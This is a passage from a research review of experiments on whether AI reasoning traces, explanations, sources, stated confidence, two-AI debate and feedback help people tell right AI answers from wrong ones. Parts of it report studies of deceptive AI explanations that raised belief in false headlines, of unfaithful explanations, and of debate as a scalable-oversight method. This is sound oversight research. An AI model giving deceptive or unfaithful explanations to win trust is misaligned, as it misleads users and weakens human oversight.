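| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw full traces accepted 75% of the right answers, nearly 15 percentage points more than people who saw none. Their acceptance of wrong answers was almost exactly the same, at 54%. If the traces had only made people more willing to accept any answer, d', which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, would have stayed at 0.16, and they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. Wrong answers made up 42% of the answers people accepted with traces and 47% without.

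One-sided arguments for the answer are closer to the researchers' description, because people who read them accepted about four percentage points more of the wrong answers, though they also accepted nearly 14 points more of the right ones.

These results don't establish that traces help, either. There were 25 people in each condition, so every percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in d' from 0.16 to 0.57 would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, and the effect of traces on the acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The true uncertainty is larger, because one trusting person can accept four wrong answers. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to make d' look smaller than it is for a typical individual.

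The results for people who knew least are encouraging, though they rest on even fewer judgements. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a full trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with a full trace and 80.0% with the answer alone. A trace may help people who cannot solve the problem themselves but distract people who think they already know the answer.

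Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a full trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. Based on a calculation from the published rates, about 55% of the answers with traces that participants found helpful were right, compared with 44% of the answers with traces they did not. Half of all the answers were right, so finding a trace helpful should have raised a reader's confidence in the answer from 50% to about 55%.

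This resembles the earlier example from probability theory, in which a fluent writer's arguments are nearly as convincing when wrong as when right. These readers' reactions gave some indication of which answers were right, but the readers relied on them far too heavily. Reactions to summaries were even less informative. By the same calculation, about 52% of the answers with summaries readers found helpful were right, compared with 47% of the others.

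Participants could also feel they understood the AI's reasoning when the explanation was not faithful to it. They found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from DeepSeek V3, which had not produced the answers.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In the two-sided condition, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why an answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. People who read both accepted 57% of answers, the same share as people who saw the answers alone. But they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so if the effect is real, it came from being better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not from being more or less willing to agree.

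The table does not support Palod and colleagues' view that only this display truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. d' was slightly higher with full traces, and people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either display. Trace summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although by smaller margins.

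Two-sided arguments and full traces mainly differ in which mistakes they lead people to make. Readers of two-sided arguments accepted about seven percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than readers of traces, and about seven points fewer of the right ones. The AI in this experiment was right half the time, so the two effects cancel out unless one kind of mistake is worse. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, readers of two-sided arguments would reject about nine more right answers for every extra wrong answer they rejected. That might be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer is dangerous, as with drug doses, but not for restaurant recommendations.

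It is also unclear why the two-sided text worked, if it did. The AI correctly answered one problem, which asked for the value of an integral. V3's case against that answer listed mistakes a careless person might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but identified none in the solution. An attentive reader might notice that these objections were only hypothetical. If V3's objections to wrong answers were usually more specific, they would help in the way Goldman's account of debate suggests. But any benefit could also have come from the length of the two-sided texts, which could be twice as long as the one-sided ones, or from their reminder to every reader that the answer might be wrong. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people only the objections and others only a general warning.

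### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on two very different tasks with university students in science and engineering.

The first task used nine-panel grids of shapes with one panel missing. In a small initial experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel on their own, then saw an AI's choice, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Some explanations were in words, and others were heatmaps of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's choice, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's choice, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

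A second experiment had 20 students in each condition and used an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's choice got 53.5% right, and those who also read a verbal explanation got 57.0%, a difference that may well be due to chance. Copying the AI every time would have scored 60%, better than either group.

When the AI was wrong, students who read an explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. In the original version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded that explanations made students substantially less likely to recover from the AI's errors on these puzzles. They have since retitled the paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and no longer treat these differences in recovery as statistically significant. They now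 conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task.

A cautious reading of this comparison seems right, because the two groups differed in more than whether they saw explanations. The researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the choices and explanations for one group, while an image-analysis program supplied the choices and probabilities for the other. Students who saw explanations may have had puzzles on which the AI's mistakes were harder to correct.

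The second task used LSAT questions, again with an AI that answered six out of ten correctly and 20 students in each condition. This time explanations made a large difference.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
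| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations accepted many more of its right answers than students who did not, and they also found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong. If the explanations had only persuaded students to agree with the AI, they would have made students worse at correcting its errors. Even with explanations, students failed to find the right answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

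Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped on the LSAT questions but not on the visual puzzles because of how people process them. A reader has to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture before comparing it with the puzzle. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can check the explanation directly against the argument. This fits the idea that displayed reasoning helps most where steps are easy to check. But the tasks also differed in the models, the explanations and the way students saw probabilities, so the comparison cannot show that language was the reason.

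### Why the two LSAT experiments disagree

Showing the AI's reasoning in words had no effect on LSAT scores in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment but raised them by 24 percentage points in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with 20 students per condition. The table compares the groups that saw only answers with those that also saw the AI's summary or explanation.

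| | Fernandes and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy of people who saw the answer alone | 61.8% | 48.5% |
| Accuracy of people who also saw reasoning | 61.1% | 72.5% |
| Form of the reasoning | Summary of the model's trace | One or two sentences on every option |
| Further questions to the AI | Unlimited | None |
| People in the two groups | 376 US adults | 40 university students |

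Cohen's students who saw only the AI's answers scored 11.5 points below the AI, so they could have improved just by copying it. The equivalent group in Fernandes's study scored nearly 12 points above their AI and would have done worse by copying it.

This accounts for only some of the disagreement. In Cohen's experiment, 16 of the 24 percentage points gained in accuracy came from the six questions in ten that the AI answered correctly, where students accepted its answer 26.7 points more often. The other 8 came from the four it got wrong, where students recovered from its errors 20 points more often. Greater willingness to agree with the AI could explain the 16 points but not the 8.

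Access to the chatbot probably matters too. Fernandes's participants had to send at least one message per question and could send as many more as they wanted. The group without summaries was supposed to see only final answers, but its members could still ask about a particular option or try out their own arguments, so some may have learned much of what a summary would have contained. Cohen's students without explanations could learn only which option the AI preferred.

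The two kinds of reasoning were also quite different. A summary of a trace mostly recounts how the model reached its answer. Cohen and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each of the four options and its relation to the argument in a sentence or two. When the AI had chosen wrongly, students could still read a fair description of the right option and realise that it fitted better. As in Palod's two-sided condition, the reader sees more than the case for a single answer.

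Comments on the options are not enough by themselves, however, since the expert explanations raised accuracy to only 55.5%. Cohen and colleagues took these from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had shortened the explanations in a commercial preparation guide to at most two sentences. The guide explained only the correct options, so Bansal and colleagues wrote matching explanations for the others. These explanations may have been less clear than ChatGPT-5's, or trying to make the explanations for right and wrong options sound alike may have removed clues that remained in the AI's comments.

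Finally, the participants may have needed different kinds of help. Nearly all of Fernandes's participants were native English speakers. Cohen and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and paid in Israeli shekels, so many of their students were probably reading in a second language. The students were required to have good English but were not tested on it. LSAT questions often turn on small differences in wording, and a plain restatement of each option could help such a reader understand the question, whichever answer the AI chose. Difficulty with English would also explain why the students did so poorly without explanations. It is less likely that the answer-only group had weaker students by chance, because the students who saw probabilities did just as poorly.

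An experiment could settle much of this by giving native and non-native speakers the same questions and the same model, while varying the form of the reasoning and whether participants can ask follow-up questions. If reasoning that commented on every option improved error recovery for native speakers who could not ask follow-up questions, the content of the reasoning would be the likely cause.

Even then, the result might not carry over easily to ordinary use. An LSAT question comes with a short list of possible answers, one of which is right, so a model can cover all of them. When a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, there is no such list, so the system would have to generate the right answer as an alternative before it could provide any useful information about it.

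## Experiments that plant errors in the reasoning

When people in the experiments above accepted a wrong answer, the researchers usually couldn't tell whether those people had looked for the mistake and missed it or hadn't looked at all. Other researchers plant a mistake by altering one step in reasoning they have already checked, then show the original to some people and the altered version to others. In reasoning about a landlord's notice period, for instance, they could delete the sentence that establishes the type of lease, add one that contradicts it, or cite a clause that isn't in the lease.

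Because the researchers know which step is wrong, they can count how often readers notice it and how often readers report errors in sound reasoning (false alarms). They can also see whether a flaw makes people less willing to accept the answer.

### Contradictions, invented details and omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this method on moral questions. Each of 800 American crowd workers saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some examples unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. They removed a step that the verdict depended on, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

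They then asked readers whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". Readers said yes for 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but for only 39.4% of the omissions. Readers also said yes for 15.5% of the clean reasoning. These rates give a d' of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions.

Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but to notice an omission they have to work out what should have been there. Goldman has the same worry about objections that a novice has never heard of. Readers may not even feel that anything is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact, while others read the neutral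 fact and only one side's arguments.

People who read one side of the argument and people who read both considered their information equally adequate, and those who read one side were slightly more confident in their decisions (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). But about 88% of people who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read both sides and 23% of those who read only the case against. Some of the people who had read one side later saw the arguments they had missed, and about a third of them changed their recommendation.

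The figure of 39.4% may still understate readers' ability to notice omissions. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Others may have noticed a gap but not considered it a "factual or logical error". The researchers put the same question to an AI model, which flagged 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it flagged 79%, with no more false alarms. When they told it specifically to look for missing premises, it flagged 90% of the omissions but also half of the clean reasoning. They did not test these instructions on people, so it is unclear whether similar ones would help readers notice omissions or just lead them to flag more reasoning as wrong.

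Some omissions are also easier to spot than others, since mock jurors did notice a missing control group. Omissions seem to be common in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check reasoning from six models with no planted errors, it reported omissions more often than any other fault. That result depends on what counts as an omission. When the researchers compared two AI judges on other reasoning, the judges disagreed mainly about subtle omissions.

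### Why agreement reveals little on moral questions

Park and colleagues also asked people how far they agreed with the verdict, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who missed a planted error averaged 4.08, close to the 4.21 for reasoning without planted errors, while those who reported an error averaged 3.30. These averages combine two versions of each scenario, one with a verdict that matched the label in a published set of moral test cases and one with the opposite verdict. The combined averages suggest overreliance among people who missed the error, but the results look different when the two versions are separated.

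| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matched label | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Agreement, verdict matched label | Agreement, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

When the reasoning had no errors, reversing the verdict changed agreement by more than three points. No planted error lowered agreement by more than about 1.2 points. People mostly agreed with verdicts they would probably have reached themselves. For example, someone who thinks pushing into a queue is wrong can agree with a verdict that it is wrong, even if the reasoning mentions a person who isn't in the picture.

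A person who agrees with the AI's verdict has not overrelied on it if the verdict is right. The researchers did not ask for people's own views first, so they cannot tell whether the AI changed anyone's mind. The label is only the annotators' consensus, so a reader who disagrees with it has not necessarily made a mistake. Agreement would be a better measure for a tax question, where the reader has no strong opinion and the answer is factual.

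Disagreement with the verdict probably affected the error reports too. People reported errors in 4% of the clean reasoning when the verdict matched the label, but in 27% when it did not. Some may have disliked the conclusion and assumed the reasoning was faulty. So noticing errors could cause disagreement or result from it.

Park and colleagues also report how many people missed an error but agreed strongly with the verdict or trusted the system. Their overall figure for omissions is 27.5%, but their figures for the two verdicts are 42% and 35%, which cannot average to 27.5%. The share is highest for omissions in both sets of figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

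The researchers also varied the wording, using words such as "might" and "seems" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in a confident one. People reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7 respectively.

These percentages appear to include the clean reasoning, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people worse at noticing errors, or less willing to report any error, real or imagined. Park and colleagues found the largest drop for omissions, which suggests that people missed at least some real errors because of the wording.

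### Rejecting right answers because of bad reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI's reasoning about factual claims. They gave 68 people six questions each, such as "Is Miami a city on the American West Coast?" The AI correctly answered no, with either sound or flawed reasoning. The sound reasoning placed Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic coast. The flawed reasoning placed it in California, but then said it was on the Atlantic. Across all the questions, people accepted the AI's answer 94% of the time with sound reasoning and 86% of the time with flawed reasoning.

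The AI's answers may all have been right. Sun and colleagues describe no condition in which the answer was wrong, and in their one published example the right answer accompanies both the sound and the flawed reasoning. If that was true throughout, people rejected 14% of right answers when the reasoning was flawed (about 29 of 204 decisions) and 6% when it was sound (about 12 of 204), so flawed reasoning led them to make more wrong decisions. No group saw answers without any reasoning available, so part of the difference may come from sound reasoning making people more willing to accept an answer.

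The people who rejected those answers had some reason to, since a source that puts Miami in California is probably less reliable on other matters too. One participant wrote that "the final answer seemed more right" than the reasoning, and became more wary as a result. But rejecting an answer because of a flaw in its reasoning helps only if such flaws are a good enough sign that the answer is wrong.

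Suppose an AI is right 80 times in 100, and its reasoning has a visible flaw for 8 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Flaws are then four times as common among wrong answers (40% versus 10%). But a reader who spots every flaw and rejects those 16 answers makes 80 correct judgements, the same as someone who accepts everything, because the reader rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. The reader would do better to treat a flaw as a reason to check the answer elsewhere, especially as displayed reasoning can be an inaccurate account of how the AI reached the answer.

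Sun and colleagues also added to some of the reasoning a sentence in which the AI expressed certainty or hesitation. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI expressed certainty, 91% when no sentence was added and 84% when the AI expressed hesitation. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the AI's stated confidence was no guide to its quality. Unlike the confident wording in the moral experiment, the sentence expressing certainty increased trust in the AI system. An outright statement of confidence may be more noticeable than a few changed words. Each participant also saw all three versions, which would have made the contrast clearer.

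The timing of the reasoning made no clear difference. People accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% after a short delay and 88% when they had to click to see it. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Why the preferred formats were not the best for checking

In September 2026, Lim and colleagues published a comparison of six ways to lay out reasoning. They recruited 50 people from university classes and used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles and to answer questions about short texts. For the error test, each participant checked one problem in all six formats, some of which contained an error. Participants then chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI answers.

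| Format | People who found it most helpful | Flawed versions noticed | False alarms | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
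| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

The last column counts only people who picked out a particular step in a flawed version. The other five participants found the formats equally helpful.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people preferred formats that were worse for checking. The false alarms are weak evidence for this, because a difference between 2 in 26 and 5 in 26 could easily be chance. The results for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, because nearly everyone found it in plain reasoning but only 12 of 21 did when a plan came first, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. However, only two more people preferred the planned format than preferred plain reasoning, and the series of smaller questions was as popular as plain reasoning and nearly as good for finding errors.

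The participants' other answers suggest why the planned format was popular. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain reasoning and 6 chose the planned format. When asked which gave them the most confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 4 chose plain reasoning and 16 chose the planned format. So people apparently had some idea of which format exposed errors, but may have valued the confidence that a plan gave them. A plan shows how a solution is organised, but it may also make a faulty step harder to identify, because the same mistake can appear in both the plan and the solution.

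Participants noticed over 90% of the flawed versions in every format, even the direct answer, which offered almost nothing to inspect. This may be because they saw sound and flawed versions of the same problem and could compare them, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one version.

Detection was lower in an experiment without that advantage. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten solutions each to school mathematics problems, and nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly, and those who used an interactive diagram of the steps judged 85.6% correctly. But calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Because each student saw only one sound solution, it is hard to tell from the scores whether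 the diagram made students better at telling sound solutions from flawed ones or just more likely to call any solution wrong.

### Wrong conclusions without a visible flaw

Readers in these experiments could often find the flaw without outside help, because the picture was on the screen, the students could do the arithmetic, and many people know where Miami is. The results show that a good share of readers pay attention to displayed reasoning and notice when it conflicts with itself or with something they can check. Sun and colleagues also found that such flaws can make readers less likely to accept the answer.

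Wrong reasoning does not always contain a conflict of this kind. A model might start from a tax rule that the government has since repealed, apply it correctly and arrive at the wrong amount. Only a reader who knows about the repeal would notice the error. In the example with 100 answers, 12 of the 20 wrong ones have no visible flaw, so even a perfectly attentive reader would accept them. An experiment that plants visible flaws cannot measure how often reasoning without them misleads people.

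The clean reasoning for reversed moral verdicts comes close to this situation. If the verdict was wrong, something in the argument for it was presumably wrong too, but 73% of readers reported no error. Most were not misled, as their average agreement was only 2.54 out of 7. They could reject the conclusion because they had their own moral views, whereas someone asking about an unfamiliar tax rule would have nothing comparable to judge the answer by.

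Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested the effect of wrong AI conclusions with and without explanations. About half of the 1,192 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing an AI's assessment. To produce the wrong assessments, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because" for false headlines. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.3. When the AI wrongly called true headlines false, the label alone lowered belief by 1.7 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.7.

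Explanations that did not logically support the label were less persuasive for false headlines, lowering belief by about 0.35 points compared with those that did. Logical support made no clear difference for true headlines. So people could sometimes tell that a reason didn't support a conclusion, which takes no special knowledge. They had more trouble when the reason did support the conclusion but was false or misleading. GPT-3 is a much older model and its explanations were only a sentence or two long, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems.

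## Experiments on ways to make AI answers easier to judge

Readers who cannot tell that a plausible reason is false may need other help judging an AI's answer. Researchers have tried adding easier checks, links to sources, statements of confidence, a second AI that argues the other side, and feedback on earlier answers. They have also tried withholding the AI's answer until people have given their own. Most of these methods help some people reject some wrong answers, but they often take time and may also lead people to reject more right answers.

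### Answers that are cheaper to check

People may accept wrong AI answers because checking seems like more work than it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe people as weighing the effort and benefits of each option. They can accept the AI's answer with no effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. This could explain some of the disappointing results with LSAT questions, where reading an explanation may take about as much effort as working through the question.

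The researchers tested the idea with mazes that were 10 to 50 squares wide and had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

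On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change overreliance. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Most of the AI's suggestions were right, so accuracy would probably have fallen if people had just become more suspicious of all of them.

In a second experiment, people got the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. That is a very small group, and a system that can detect where its reasoning fails could usually correct the answer instead.

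People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that users may check an answer more carefully when it matters to them, if they can check it. In the last experiment, people chose between full pay without an explanation and lower pay with one. They gave up about two cents more per maze for a highlighted route than for written directions.

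Mazes suit this method unusually well because the explanation contained everything needed to check the answer, and people can see whether a line crosses a wall without any training.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Many AI products try to make facts easier to check by linking to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such links with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

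The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly. Wrong answers therefore tended to seem more plausible than right ones. People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which gives a negative d' in the table. The table's last column is calculated from the published rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
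|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, though that difference may be due to chance. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop for wrong answers.

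The best display again depends on how accurate the AI is. In this experiment, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, they would have scored about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both.

Sources added about 20 seconds per question on average, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Clicking took about a minute longer per question. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the links were real and mostly accurate. Links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong, so links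 may partly reassure people who never open them.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

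Many people accepted claims that contradicted the figures beside them. Park and colleagues' readers reported a similar share of contradictions, about 69%, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors. People who just want an answer may look less closely. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, but this would not help with the nine wrong explanations that were consistent.

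### Stating how sure the model is

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question. Its model confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives, and users don't normally see this probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared model confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. Their 301 participants read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

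The researchers measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while readers who saw ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The models therefore had much more information about which answers were right than their explanations conveyed. Readers of the exam answers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

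Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers scored 54% on discrimination with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference that is probably due to chance. These results are consistent with people treating the amount of explanation as a sign of knowledge.

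In this part of the study, every explanation opened by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a system that reports its confidence honestly, but the study did not test such a system. People who used one for weeks might learn to take the wording more seriously.

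Readers who judged the AI's answers more accurately still did not give better answers themselves. On the exam questions, people had to choose an option, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices either; learning that the model is unsure does not show a reader which of the other options is right.

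Stated uncertainty is probably more useful when someone can act on it, for example by asking a pharmacist. It takes almost no time to read. But people will also doubt right answers that come with "I am not sure", and the wording is worth following only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI. Each debater tries to win by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge is in a similar position to Goldman's novice listening to two experts, but can be sure that the debaters are equally capable.

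Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that in early experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Results improved when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that these debates helped judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. But the judges may have benefited partly because the debaters gave them facts from the hidden text. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

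Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Each person judged whether scientific claims were true, before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and could ask questions between rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

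Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and about 56% with the single adviser. The single adviser led them to abandon a right answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Sceptical participants also did better with debate, at 69.0% compared with 64.3%, but that gap may be due to chance.

Debate also improved calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who always said "50%" would have scored 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after hearing a single adviser.

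*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a stronger model and less familiar topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Neither debater had a text that the human judges couldn't see. People who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who had a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

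The gain of 16 points probably exaggerates the benefit. The debate group began well below 50%, so a debate that merely left everyone guessing would have raised its accuracy to that level. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, using group sizes inferred from the published percentages. The improvement is real, but the lead over the single-adviser group could still be due to chance, because that group had only about 80 people.

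People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so they were overconfident but more accurate than the rest. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. In Salerno and colleagues' mock juries, by contrast, discussion helped people who had heard specific flaws pointed out.

### When a single adviser does better

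These comparisons assume that a single adviser is wrong half the time, and most AI products are wrong much less often. In Rahman and colleagues' results, people gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for it, and in 37% where the adviser argued against it. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in about 79% of sessions, compared with 70% for debate. A single adviser would match debate if it were right about 70% of the time.

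This is because a debate gives both answers equal support and does not reveal which one the system considers more likely. When the system is accurate, people lose useful information. A debate would still stop more people from believing a wrong answer. In the example with 90% accuracy, replacing the adviser with a debate would prevent about 3 wrong beliefs per 100 questions but lead people to reject about 12 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer is at least roughly four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

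Debate therefore seems better suited to a system that users have reason to distrust than to everyday questions. It is also slow: each session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes. A product could instead give its preferred answer and the best case against it, similar to the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment. A person could read that in a minute or two but would not see each side answer the other.

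### Telling people when the AI was wrong

Feedback on earlier answers shows people an assistant's track record, which Goldman considers a novice's best evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people can learn how reliable an assistant is, with and without such feedback.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these questions with an AI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some people and always wrong for others. Some experiments also included an assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's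 original answer. The table shows how often it changed people's minds.

| Experiment | Final question | Told the right answers? | Persuaded by assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
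| 3 | One they were confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

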